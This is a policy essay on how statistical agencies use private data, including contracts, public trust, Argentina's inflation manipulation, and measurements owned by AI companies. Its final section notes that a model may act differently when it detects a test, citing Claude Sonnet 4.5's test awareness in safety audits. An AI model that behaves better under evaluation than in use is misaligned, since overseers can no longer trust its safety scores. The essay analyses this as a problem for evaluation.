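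The office's legal right to demand information was not enough, even though the data would have been better than a survey's, since people forget what they buy. The regulator's objection applies mainly to linking purchases to people. Norwegian retail chains still share sales data for the price index, which can be calculated without knowing who bought what. Employment data falls between these two cases. A payroll record is about a named person's job and pay, but statisticians can work with totals for each firm. They could not then follow individual workers or match them with other records, which is a large part of what makes payroll data attractive.

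The United States has no general law like the British or European ones. If Congress passed one, it would need enforcement, since state laws that make the jobs survey compulsory have had little effect.

### What a contract can add

Where the law doesn't compel supply, agencies have to rely on contracts. The Fed had been getting ADP's records as a favour, and after ADP cut it off, Groshen argued that without long-term agreements, companies can withdraw at any time. Paying for data would help, because it gives both sides obligations that a court can enforce.

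A notice period is the simplest protection. Twelve months' notice from 28 August 2025 would have kept the Fed supplied throughout the shutdown and for nine months after it. The right length depends on how long it takes to replace the data. Britain's new labour force survey is already more than two years late, so a year would be far too short for an agency that had to build a household survey. Notice gives no protection if the supplier goes bankrupt, and a supplier that is about to stop providing data has little reason to keep it clean.

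Software buyers often ask for the code to be held in escrow, meaning that a third party keeps it and releases it if the vendor closes or breaks the contract. This suits a model that runs on public inputs, since the agency could take it over and keep publishing. It would not have helped the Fed, whose staff had written their own code and lost access to the payroll records. Even where the inputs survive, the agency would inherit a model that it had never run and that would start to drift if nobody refitted it. An escrow clause should therefore cover the training data and instructions for refitting, and the agency should try rebuilding the model from the deposit once a year, so that it finds any missing files before it needs them.

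Buying from several suppliers protects against the loss of any one. The table shows the typical error when an agency averages the estimates of one, two or three payroll companies, each with a standard error of 80,000 jobs.

| Suppliers | Errors unrelated | Errors with a correlation of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 46,000 | 65,000 |
| 2 | 57,000 | 69,000 |
| 1 | 80,000 | 80,000 |

With three suppliers, losing one raises the error by 4,000 to 11,000 jobs, which users would barely notice. The second column is probably more realistic, since payroll companies tend to miss the same new and very small firms. In that case, extra suppliers add less accuracy, but they still let the agency keep publishing the figure if one drops out, and they hold prices down at renewal. The agency has to pay for all of them. Some data has no second supplier, as Istat and INEGI found with Twitter, and suppliers can merge.

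The agency can deal with breaks through parallel running, in which it publishes or at least calculates the old and new series side by side. Britain did this before it switched its grocery prices to scanner data. For jobs, the overlap would have to be long. Given the rough errors above, the gap between a payroll company's monthly change and the survey's has a standard deviation of about 109,000, so after 12 months the average gap would still be uncertain by about 31,000 jobs a month. Asking the supplier for its past records is much quicker than waiting. The agency needs the records as they stood at the time, because a history recalculated with today's method will look smoother than the original.

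An agency needs a parallel run when it leaves a supplier as well as when it takes one on. The old supplier has to keep delivering while the new one starts, so the notice period should be at least as long as the overlap the agency wants. The same clause can require the supplier to announce changes of method beforehand and deliver both versions for some months, and the agency could then publish the difference. This covers deliberate changes, but the supplier may not notice when its client list changes, so the contract also has to require a regular breakdown of clients by size, industry and how long they have been clients.

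The Fed may soon need such terms if its task force on data recommends using more private sources. Reuters reports that the most consequential recommendations would probably need the approval of chairman Kevin Warsh's colleagues (*Fed's Warsh taps broad group of Fed outsiders to oversee review*, 2026).

If Dayen's sources are right about ADP's motive, agencies also need a clause about publicity. The Fed could have kept the arrangement quiet, since a central bank can consult whatever data it likes, but the UN principles require a statistical office to explain its sources. Any decent methods page would contain more than Waller's footnote did. The contract should give the office the right to name the supplier and describe the data from the first day. Some companies will refuse, and the office will have to do without their data.

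## Would the public trust the numbers?

Once an agency names its supplier, people can ask whether they trust that company as well as the government. A politician may want a jobs or inflation figure to come out higher or lower because voters will judge the government by it. A company is more likely to want to know the figure before anyone else, or to please clients whose costs depend on it. Private data can help protect a statistic from political interference, but using them exposes it to commercial interests.

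### The dismissal of Erika McEntarfer

On Friday 1 August 2025, the Bureau of Labor Statistics reported that the US economy had added only 73,000 jobs in July. It also cut its earlier figures for May and June by a combined 258,000 jobs, as Maher, Egan and Wallace reported in *Trump fires a senior official over jobs numbers*. Such revisions are routine, partly because some employers reply late. Hours later, President Trump fired the Bureau's commissioner, Erika McEntarfer, and called the numbers "RIGGED". He also wrote that McEntarfer had "faked the Jobs Numbers before the Election" to help Kamala Harris, according to the Washington Examiner's *Trump fires top labor statistics official after weak jobs report*.

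There was no evidence for either claim, and the one about the election fits the record badly. In August 2024, eleven weeks before the vote, the Bureau announced that its survey had probably overcounted jobs by 818,000. An agency trying to make the sitting government look good would have had little reason to publish that.

The Bureau has continued to publish bad news for the administration since then. Mutikani reports that its figures showed job losses in some months of 2025 and 2026 and a jump in inflation, and that the jobs report of August 2026 contained the largest downward revisions since those that led to McEntarfer's dismissal. Aaron Sojourner, a labour economist, said in Bloomberg Tax's *Trump's BLS Pick to Contend With Leadership Vacuum, Staff Losses* (2026) that political influence over the figures was a legitimate concern but had not yet happened. Heidi Shierholz of the Economic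 Policy Institute expected whistleblowers to expose any meddling, and thought lost trust and withheld resources might do more damage in the long run.

Trump's first choice to replace McEntarfer, E.J. Antoni, had advocated publishing the jobs figure quarterly instead of monthly. If he had been confirmed and done so, ADP's estimate would have become the best-known monthly count of American jobs without anyone deciding that it should. The White House withdrew the nomination after several Republican senators objected.

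### Trust before and after

In a YouGov survey, 50 percent of Americans disapproved of the dismissal and 27 percent approved. When YouGov showed people the president's reasoning in another poll and asked whether the dismissal was justified, 36 percent said no, 18 percent said yes, and nearly half gave neither answer.

Several pollsters had already asked about trust in official figures, which allows a comparison. Each poll in the table had 1,000 to 1,200 adult respondents per round.

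| What people said | Pollster | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| They tend to trust federal statistics | NORC, for the American Statistical Association | 55% (June 2025) | 51% (September 2026) |
| They tend to trust federal statistics | SSRS | 53% (June 2025) | 47% (March 2026) |
| They have a great deal or quite a lot of confidence in federal statistics | SSRS | 27% (June 2025) | 20% (March 2026) |
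| They trust federal information on jobs a great deal or quite a bit | AP-NORC | 25% (2024) | 15% (2026) |
| They trust federal information on inflation a great deal or quite a bit | AP-NORC | 26% (2024) | 18% (2026) |

The figures come from the American Statistical Association's *Assessing and Monitoring the Health of Federal Statistics*, SSRS (2026) and AP-NORC's *State of the Facts 2026* (2026). All five fell, though the drop in the top row is small enough to be due to chance. The AP-NORC comparison starts a year earlier than the others, under a different president, so it covers much more than the dismissal.

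The monthly interviews give little sign that the dismissal itself lowered trust. According to the American Statistical Association's *Federal Data Use and Perspectives on Federal Statistics* (2025), 36 percent of adults agreed in late July 2025 that federal statistics are generally accurate, and 39 percent agreed in late August, three weeks after the dismissal. The share fell to 32 percent a month later, after the Bureau had announced its estimate of a 911,000-job overcount. The Bureau's honest correction of an error may have hurt its reputation more than the president's accusation did, although one monthly drop is weak evidence.

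Party matters more than either event. AP-NORC asked how much people trust federal agencies for information about the government. Between 2024 and 2026, the share with at least moderate trust rose from 26 to 49 percent among Republicans and fell from 72 to 41 percent among Democrats. Many people therefore seem to be judging the president. YouGov (2026) found that 62 percent of Democrats and 26 percent of Republicans thought the official unemployment rate was too low.

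In YouGov's *Trust in Government Agencies* (2026), a February poll of 1,063 adult citizens, 30 percent called the Bureau trustworthy and 21 percent untrustworthy. The other half chose neither or didn't know.

### Argentina's false inflation figures

In January 2007 Argentina's government took control of the consumer price index by removing the official in charge of it at INDEC, the national statistical office. The published inflation rate then fell well below what shoppers were experiencing. The government had a financial as well as a political motive to understate inflation, because it had issued bonds whose payments rose with the index.

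Alberto Cavallo, then a graduate student in the United States, exposed the gap with his online supermarket prices, which rose by 20.14 percent a year while the official figure was 8.38 percent. Over the three and a half years to March 2011,

$$1.2014^{3.5}\approx1.90\qquad\text{and}\qquad1.0838^{3.5}\approx1.33$$

so a basket that cost 100 pesos at the start would have cost about 190 pesos by Cavallo's measure and 133 by the government's. An employee whose pay rose with the official index would have lost 30 percent of its buying power.

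In 2011 the government fined economic consultancies that published their own, higher estimates. Opposition members of Congress, whom it couldn't fine for what they said in parliament, started announcing the average of those estimates each month. *The Economist* dropped the official figures in 2012 and used an index from Cavallo's company, PriceStats. In February 2013 the International Monetary Fund censured Argentina over the quality of its data, its first censure of any country. The manipulation ended only after a new government took office in December 2015, suspended the index and had it rebuilt.

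This is the strongest case for private measurement, and it worked because Cavallo's index was separate from INDEC. People could compare the two (level 1), and no Argentine minister could fire a researcher abroad. If INDEC had bought its inflation rate from a vendor, ministers could have picked the vendor and cancelled the contract when they disliked the result. An agency that replaces its own survey with a private estimate (level 4) also loses one of the independent sources that might have exposed it.

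A private index can reveal only large lies, though. Argentina's gap was almost 12 points, but Truflation's index was about 1.7 points below official US inflation in early 2026 with no sign that anyone had manipulated either figure. If a government understated inflation by half a point each year, the gap would look like an ordinary difference in method. Social Security, the US public pension, pays out more than $1.5 trillion a year and rises with consumer prices, so understating inflation by half a point would save the government over $7 billion in the first year.

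Private data can also vindicate an agency. ADP's employment figures were weakening in the summer of 2025, before the Bureau revised its May and June figures. Anyone who suspected the Bureau of inventing the slowdown could see some of it in the records of a company with no stake in the Bureau's reputation.

### Who gains from knowing first

A proprietary nowcast also carries commercial risks, because the vendor might sell its estimate early to some customers, trade on it, or have clients who gain if the figure moves.

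Thomson Reuters used to sell early access to a well-known opinion figure, the University of Michigan's index of consumer sentiment. Until 2013 its subscribers received the index at 9:55, five minutes before the public, and customers who paid for a feed for trading computers received it two seconds before that. The company stopped selling the two-second lead when New York's attorney general began to investigate. Even the five-minute lead would break the rules for an official statistic in the United States.

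The best-known case of trading on a privately produced number is Libor, an interest rate that set the payments on trillions of dollars of loans and other contracts. Banks supplied the estimates used to calculate it while their traders held contracts whose value depended on it. Some traders asked colleagues to raise or lower the estimates, and from 2012 regulators in several countries fined banks billions of dollars. Nobody has shown anything similar for a payroll or price index. But JPMorgan and Vanguard, which supplied data for *Private Canaries*, are among the world's largest financial firms, and a statistical office that used their records would need rules about who inside those firms can see what.

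A company's clients can also have a stake in the figures it produces. A payroll company works for employers, some of whom pay wages that rise with the inflation or earnings figures. Adobe's paying customers include the online shops whose prices it measures. These interests could affect the figures without any falsification, because statisticians choose among many defensible methods, and a company may prefer the one that annoys its customers least.

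### What simultaneous release protects

The Bureau broke the US rule of simultaneous release more than once in 2024. The Department of Labor Office of Inspector General's *BLS Reduced Risk of Improper Disclosure of Essential Economic Information* (2026) reviewed three sets of lapses.

- **The inflation emails.** In January and February, an employee emailed unpublished details of how the Bureau calculates used-car prices and rents to groups of 19, 7 and 50 outsiders at banks, investment firms and trading companies. One email contained a wrong conclusion. The employee called the recipients "super users".
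- **The early inflation figures.** On 15 May, a contractor started the release process at 7:58 instead of 8:00. Two minutes was enough to get round a safeguard, and the new copying software got round another by finding an open route when the firewall blocked the usual one. The data went online 31 minutes early, and users of 72 internet service providers opened them.
- **The late benchmark.** On 21 August, a file with the previous day's timestamp held up the announcement of the 818,000-job correction for 34 minutes. Staff meanwhile gave the number to people who phoned or emailed.

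The effects were probably small. The inspector general found no evidence that the emails gave their recipients an advantage. McEntarfer said the Treasury bond market did not move noticeably on the day of the early inflation release, according to Mutikani. Outside experts concluded in the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Team of Experts Report* (2024) that none of the incidents affected the accuracy of the data. But the emails were embarrassing because the employee had been in touch with firms including JPMorgan and BlackRock, as Bloomberg News reported in *JPMorgan, BlackRock among BLS economist's CPI 'Super Users'* (2024).

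These lapses came to light because a public rule existed and people complained when the Bureau broke it. A vendor usually breaks no such rule when it sells its best customers access to a number half an hour early.

Using private data would make the rule harder to keep even if the vendor behaved well, because the vendor would know part of the official figure in advance. Suppose the survey has a standard error of 74,000 jobs and a payroll company's records one of 80,000, with unrelated errors. An agency that combines them in the best proportions gives the payroll records a weight of

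$$w=\frac{74^2}{74^2+80^2}=0.46$$

Suppose also that the error in traders' own estimate of the true change in jobs has a standard deviation of 60,000. The table shows how far a trader's estimate would typically be from the official figure, with and without access to the payroll records.

| The official figure uses | Trader without the payroll records | Trader with them |
|---|---|---|
| The survey alone | 95,000 | 88,000 |
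| The survey and the payroll records | 81,000 | 48,000 |

Seeing the records early would now cut a trader's error in forecasting the official figure by only 7 percent, but it would cut that error by 41 percent if the figure used the records. The agency could reduce the problem by having the company publish its own total beforehand, as ADP already does, or by banning it from selling the records or trading on them before the release. It could also buy from several companies, so that no single company's records reveal much of the official figure. Purchased data that feed a single small category, such as car sales in the price index, pose much less risk.

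### What people think of AI and company data in statistics

Nobody seems to have asked a large sample of the public whether they would believe an unemployment or inflation rate based on a company's data or an AI model. The available surveys cover related subjects.

In Britain, trust in the statistical office is high. Research Live (2024) reports that 87 percent of the 2,634 adults in the 2023 Public Confidence in Official Statistics survey trusted the ONS, 83 percent thought official statistics accurate, and 72 percent thought them free from political interference. The headline questions did not mention AI or private suppliers. Interviews ran from 4 October to 17 December 2023, just as the ONS was suspending its Labour Force Survey estimates. Since trust held up through a failure of that size, it may not depend much on the quality of the statistics.

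People are much less positive about AI. *Public trust in AI for public services remains low, survey warns* (Horton, 2025) reports on a poll of more than 2,000 UK adults for the innovation charity Nesta. Forty percent trusted the public sector to use AI responsibly, and 41 percent thought AI was dangerous and should not be used there. The poll asked about services such as health, transport and social care. People who object to an algorithm deciding on their care might not mind one that sorts grocery products into categories.

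AP-NORC came closer to this question when it asked 1,036 Americans how likely they were to accept information as fact depending on what it was based on or who had verified it.

| The information is | Extremely or very likely | Moderately likely | Not too or not at all likely |
|---|---|---|---|
| Based in data | 60% | 29% | 10% |
| Verified by scientists | 49% | 35% | 16% |
| Verified by federal government agencies | 19% | 44% | 35% |
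| Verified by a business | 13% | 44% | 42% |
| Verified by an AI bot or agent | 9% | 24% | 66% |

In 2024 government agencies led businesses by 18 points in the first column (29 to 11 percent), and two years later they led by 6. So attaching a company's name to an official figure might now reduce trust in it less than it once would have, mainly because people trust the government less. AI is clearly the least trusted of the three. However, the question is about checking facts, and people may have pictured a chatbot rather than a statistical model.

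A British experiment suggests that the choice of supplier would matter a good deal. Researchers asked people to choose between pairs of invented data-sharing arrangements. Their choices depended more on which organisations were involved than on what the data were for or what safeguards applied, according to *Levels of Public Trust*, a review by the Office for Statistics Regulation. It would therefore be hard to make up for an unpopular supplier with a good privacy policy. The review also notes that there is little research on trust in official statistics specifically.

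An agency could cheaply test whether trust in a statistic depends on how it was produced. It could show the same inflation rate to randomly chosen groups, telling one that the agency had compiled it, another that the agency had used a retailer's sales records, and a third that a company's AI model had estimated it. Each group would need about 1,100 people to give an 80 percent chance of detecting a 6-percentage-point difference in trust between two groups.

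### Does openness produce trust?

Statisticians usually assume that people will trust figures if they can see how an agency makes them, and the public appears to agree. In AP-NORC's survey, 71 percent said it was extremely or very important that factual information come with an explanation of how it was gathered. NORC found that frequent users of federal data trust the data far more than other people do, and suggested that transparency about methods might raise trust more widely.

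But people who already trust federal data are more likely to use them, and frequent users tend to be better educated, so the comparison doesn't show that openness caused the trust. Few people look at the methods. In the American Statistical Association's surveys, 42 percent of adults were not familiar with the federal statistical agencies at all. Even among people who used federal data at least quarterly, only 43 percent agreed that it is easy to find out how the agencies produce the data.

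The McEntarfer case is stronger evidence against the assumption that openness builds trust. The Bureau published its old numbers next to the new ones, and the president presented the difference as proof of fraud. Critics could not have pointed to such a difference if a vendor had quietly overwritten its past estimates.

Published revisions don't seem to be the main reason trust fell, though. Between 2024 and 2026, trust in federal information on jobs fell by 10 points. Trust in information on inflation fell by 8, even though the Bureau almost never revises the inflation rate, and the difference is well within the polls' margin of error. Trust in federal information about the environment fell by 9. An agency that stopped publishing revisions would probably gain little trust.

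Openness was more useful to the people who explain statistics to the public. On the day of the dismissal, Jacobson (2025) could report on the fact-checking site PolitiFact, in *Trump's baseless 'manipulated' data claim in firing BLS chief Erika McEntarfer*, that the claim had no basis. Economists could point to the Bureau's published reasons for its revisions and to every earlier value of each month's figure. Had the revision come from a vendor's secret model, a fact-checker could have reported that the company denied wrongdoing, but could not have checked whether the denial was true.

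## What does this teach about measurements that AI companies own?

Much of what the public knows about AI comes from measurements that private companies own. Payroll and card companies supply some of the best-known figures on how AI affects jobs and how many businesses use it. AI developers publish figures on how customers use their models and how capable and safe those models are. Official data can expose errors in some of these figures, but there is little to check the developers' test results against.

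### Young workers' jobs

The best-known evidence that AI is hurting young workers comes from ADP's payrolls. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, followed 3.5 to 5 million employees a month at a fixed set of ADP's clients. They sorted occupations into five groups by how exposed their tasks are to language models. Between November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, and June 2026, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell about 11 percent in the two most exposed groups and grew about 10 percent in the other three. The shortfall is therefore

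$$1-\frac{0.89}{1.10}\approx 0.19$$

or 19 percent. Experienced workers showed no comparable gap, and there was no sign of widespread job loss. Brynjolfsson and colleagues don't claim that AI caused the gap. In one version of the analysis, the difference between the most and least exposed groups halves, from 18 to 9 points, when they allow for the share of graduates in each occupation.

Besides ADP's data, the study relies on OpenAI's GPT-4 for its exposure scores and on Anthropic's data about its own customers for the finding that jobs declined mainly where AI replaces human work. Five other measures of exposure gave similar results, with young workers' employment falling 10 to 13 percent in the most exposed group.

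Outsiders cannot access the payroll records, but the researchers publish monthly results by occupation and offer their code on request. ADP helps fund their lab at Stanford and may review the paper to protect confidential information.

The public can make a rough check with the American Community Survey, the Census Bureau's large yearly household survey. The table shows young workers' employment growth from 2022 to 2024 in the most exposed occupations minus their growth in the least exposed, in percentage points.

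| Sector | ADP records | Census survey |
|---|---|---|
| All | −13.2 | −2.2 |
| Professional, information and financial services | −23.1 | −21.3 |
| Education, health and public administration | −7.4 | +24.5 |

The two sources agree closely on office work, but the overall gap is six times as large in ADP's records. The survey's margin of error runs from −5.5 to +1.1, so chance can't explain the difference. Some of the difference may come from a change in how the Census Bureau weighted its 2024 answers, since the survey's gap is −4.7 without weights. ADP's records also overrepresent large firms and exposed occupations.

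Wage records that employers file with the states would be a better check, because they cover nearly all employees. A Census Bureau working paper based on such records found a similar pattern by age and industry, according to Brynjolfsson and colleagues. But according to Beech's *What can federal data collection tell policymakers and researchers about artificial intelligence* (2026), the federal version doesn't include occupations and arrives four to six months late. More states are now asking employers for job titles. If all of them did, economists would have something close to a benchmark.

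The definition of the headline number has also changed. Earlier versions of the paper reported 13 percent and then 16 percent, which were regression estimates adjusted for shocks to individual firms. The 19 percent is a simpler comparison, and by that measure the July 2025 figure was 15 percent. Someone following the headlines would have seen the gap grow by 6 points, when it grew by 4 on the simpler measure. The paper explains the change, so readers of the full paper can correct for it.

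### How many businesses use AI

Public estimates of AI adoption differ from one another and from private estimates. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026) compares the Census Bureau's fortnightly survey of businesses, a university-run survey of workers, and an Atlanta Fed survey of executives. The table also uses *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a Census Bureau working paper, and the *Business Spending Report Spring 2026* (2026) from Ramp, which provides corporate cards and expense software.

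| Source | What it counts | Period | Figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Census Bureau | Businesses using AI in any function | Nov 2025–Jan 2026 | 18% |
| Census Bureau | The same, weighted by employees | Nov 2025–Jan 2026 | 32% |
| University survey | Workers using generative AI at work | Nov 2025 | 41% |
| Ramp | Businesses paying for AI | March 2026 | 50% |
| Atlanta Fed | Businesses using AI, weighted by employees | Nov 2025 | 78% |

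Weighting explains part of the spread. By October 2026, about 23 percent of firms with fewer than 50 employees used AI, and 41 percent of those with 250 or more, according to the Census Bureau data charted by the software developer Simon Willison (Willison (2026), in *The U.S. Census Bureau and "Super Intelligence"*). The large firms are only 0.9 percent of all firms but employ 56 percent of workers. With Allen's figures for each size of firm, the same answers give two averages:

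$$0.95(23)+0.026(27.9)+0.015(33.5)+0.009(40.7)\approx 23\%\ \text{of firms}$$

$$0.266(23)+0.076(27.9)+0.097(33.5)+0.562(40.7)\approx 34\%\ \text{weighted by employees}$$

The wording of the question matters about as much. Until November 2025, the Census Bureau asked whether a firm used AI "in producing goods or services". When it asked about "any of its business functions" instead, the measured rate of AI use rose from about 10 to 17 percent, according to the St. Louis Fed's *Measuring AI Adoption among Firms* (2026). Even 17 percent may be too low, since results from the European Union's survey, which asks about eight specific technologies, suggest a US rate of about 34 percent.

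Ramp's figure is the hardest to reconcile with the official one. Ramp counts payments, so it misses firms whose staff use only free versions, which should make its figure too low. Only 10 or 11 percent of Census respondents don't know whether their firm uses AI, and even if all those firms did, the official figure would be about 30 percent. The most likely explanation for the remaining gap is that Ramp's customers are a convenience sample, and firms that adopt new expense software are probably quicker to adopt AI too.

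Journalists and investors use Ramp's private data on AI adoption. In May, when both companies were preparing to go public, Axios' *Anthropic overtakes OpenAI in workplace AI adoption* (2026) reported that 34.4 percent of businesses using Ramp paid Anthropic and 32.3 percent paid OpenAI. The official survey measures only whether a firm uses AI, so nobody could use it to check the ranking.

The official series has not been stable either. Ramp's *The Census Bureau was undercounting business AI adoption* reports that changing the question in 2025 broke the series that began in 2023, and that a Census Bureau economist opposed the change for that reason. From 19 October 2026, the Bureau had to ask firms about "Super Intelligence or SI (formerly referred to as Artificial Intelligence or AI)", because an executive order had changed the government's term for the technology. The last reading under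 the old wording was 24.6 percent, according to Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*. If later readings jump or drop, nobody will know how much of the change came from the new name. The UN principles leave decisions like the wording of a survey question to statisticians. The Bureau did at least publish both wordings and the date of the change.

Ramp has changed its index too. Ramp's *How much does it cost to be AI-pilled?* says the company now focuses on spending per employee because the share of businesses using AI is "rapidly approaching 100%". TechInformed reported that Ramp's own figure for July 2026 was 56 percent.

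We can learn little about AI's effects from how many firms use it. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) found that 69 percent of nearly 6,000 firms in four countries used AI, but nine in ten executives reported no effect on employment or productivity over three years. The Census Bureau could in principle study these effects with official data, since it holds both firms' answers about AI and records of who works where, but Beech points out that it doesn't link them. According to Senator Kelly's office (2026), a Senate bill would require the Bureau to ask businesses about AI every quarter for ten years, and the government to publish a yearly report combining several sources.

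### Companies that study their own customers

Anthropic publishes regular reports on how people use Claude. Anthropic (2026) explains that it produces its measures by asking Claude set questions about anonymised conversations, including how complex the task was and how successful Claude was, which means the company's own model helps to measure its own performance.

Anthropic based its March 2026 report on a sample of a million conversations from 5 to 12 February, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's new data shows AI skill builds over time*. The sampling error is tiny, but other errors matter far more. Anthropic released the model Claude Opus 4.6 during the same period, so the week may not have been typical. In June, Anthropic (2026) switched from seven-day samples to daily sampling, which should reduce that problem but makes comparisons with earlier reports harder. The sample also covers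 only Claude's customers, so it may be a poor guide to AI use in general.

In September 2025, OpenAI published *How People Use ChatGPT*, a similar study of consumer accounts. Software classified the messages so that no researcher had to read them. This protects privacy but prevents outsiders from checking the labels against the conversations.

Economists can still test whether the results are consistent over time. Brynjolfsson and colleagues repeated their analysis with later Anthropic data, which covered business use as well as the consumer app. A one-standard-deviation increase in an occupation's automated use was associated with a drop in young workers' employment of about 10 percent in the early data and 8 percent in the later data. The similar estimates are reassuring about stability, but they don't show that the labels are correct.

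A better check is to ask users for their own records. Researchers have already collected the ChatGPT histories of 408 people who answer online surveys. A public body could invite a random sample of the population to share their records from every AI service, which would also show who uses none. Many people would refuse, especially those with embarrassing histories.

Anthropic has begun surveying its users and linking their answers to how they use Claude. Users who hand over the most work to Claude expect AI to take on more of their tasks, yet are the most optimistic about pay and job security. The survey cannot include people who have lost work to AI and never used Claude.

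A bill before the U.S. Congress would create a federal framework for AI providers to share aggregated usage data. The bill relies partly on voluntary participation. ADP also shared its records with the Federal Reserve voluntarily, until it withdrew them.

### Companies that test their own models

When a company releases a model, it usually publishes test results, many of which its own staff produced. The company chooses the tests, the version of the model, the prompts and how much computing power to use. In December 2024 OpenAI reported that its o3 model had solved about 25 percent of the problems in FrontierMath, a very hard mathematics test that the research organisation Epoch AI had built with OpenAI's money. The released version scored about 10 percent when Epoch tested it in April 2025. The difference could have arisen without any misreporting, because Epoch used a newer set of problems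 and OpenAI may have used more computing power or a stronger version.

In this respect, AI scores are easier to check than payroll estimates. Epoch could buy access to the model and run the test, while checking a payroll estimate takes a large survey of employers. But an outsider needs the developer's permission to test a model that isn't on sale, and most outsiders can't repeat a test whose questions are secret.

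METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, works partly through such permission. Its best-known measure is a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person needs for tasks that the model completes half the time. In August 2025 it estimated the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5 at 2 hours 17 minutes, with a margin of error from about one to four and a half hours. METR disclosed that OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the report before publication, because the company had shared sensitive information. METR's estimate was still more independent than one from OpenAI, but a statistical office could not let a supplier approve its press release. Government bodies that test models, such as the UK's AI Security Institute, have also relied largely on companies' cooperation.

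### Applying the tests of official statistics

The table applies four tests to the three kinds of measurement.

| Test | Payroll evidence on young workers | Companies' usage reports | Developers' test results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Could a random sample audit it? | Yes, if wage records included job titles | Yes, if auditors could read some conversations | Not for capability in general |
| Is the definition stable? | Changed in 2026, with an explanation | Sampling and labelling change between reports | Developers change tests often |
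| Is the measurer independent of what it measures? | Mostly | No | Only when outsiders run the tests |
| Can outsiders count on access? | Only while ADP agrees | Only to published totals | To models on sale, until the company retires them |

Usage reports would gain most from an audit because they have a definite population, all of a company's conversations. The random-sample correction that works for a secret jobs model would work here too. Suppose a company reports that 0.10 percent of conversations involve dangerous misuse. An auditor, bound by the same confidentiality rules as a census worker, draws 10,000 at random and finds 15, or 0.15 percent. The standard error is about 0.04 points, so the company's figure could still be right. If the true rate is 0.15 percent, the auditor would need roughly 23,000 conversations for a gap of that size to be statistically significant. A sample that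 large is feasible, and the same method would work for many safety figures about models in everyday use, such as how often they refuse reasonable requests.

The Foundation for American Innovation's *Understanding AI's Labor Market Impacts* suggests agreements under which ADP, LinkedIn and others would give the government data that researchers could link to AI usage. Such agreements would improve continued access if they included notice periods, but they would not improve independence, because each company would still decide what it records.

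### Where the comparison breaks

Random sampling requires a list of everything that could be sampled. Tax records provide one for jobs, but no list exists of all the tasks an AI model might do, so a test score depends on which tasks somebody chose to include. Suppose a model completes 80 percent of short tasks and 20 percent of long ones. A test with three short tasks for every long one gives a score of 65 percent, a test with the opposite mix gives 35 percent, and neither score is wrong. METR's margin of error accounts for chance in drawing tasks like the ones it wrote, but not for whether those were the right tasks.

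The closest thing to a list is O*NET, the Labor Department's database of more than 900 occupations and their tasks. An evaluator could sample tasks from it at random and get a defensible figure for work that people already do. But Beech notes that the average occupational profile rests on only 71 observations and some of the data date from 2006. O*NET also leaves out most of what worries safety researchers, such as whether a model would help someone build a weapon.

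Tests also go out of date much faster than surveys. Kwa, West and colleagues at METR found in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) that the time horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and perhaps every four months more recently. If a model manages one-hour tasks today, new models will get nearly full marks on a test whose longest tasks take eight hours after three doublings, which is 21 months at the slower rate and 12 at the faster one. METR has since added longer tasks. A price index can keep its definition for decades, but a capability test that keeps its questions soon stops distinguishing between new models, and its answers may end up in the training data. Evaluators can run the old and new tests side by side, as statisticians do, but only until the company retires the old models.

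The most serious difference is that the company being measured also controls the thing being measured. An employer could lie about its payroll, but the tax office has its own records and can penalise false ones. An AI company could give evaluators a version that differs from the one it sells, or train a model on material that resembles the test. It could do either without intending to deceive anyone. A model's behaviour, unlike a payroll, can also change because it is being measured. In September 2025 Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 4.5 had produced text suggesting that it was being tested in about 13 percent of the transcripts from one automated safety audit. If a model behaves better when its input looks like a test, its safety score may overstate how safe it is in use.

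Price collectors avoid part of this problem by walking into shops like any other customer. An evaluator can do the same by opening an ordinary account, testing the model without announcing it, and repeating the test at irregular intervals in case the company changes the model. That would have revealed the gap between OpenAI's o3 score and the score of the version it sold. This method doesn't work for a model that a company uses only internally, because outsiders can't open an account to test it.
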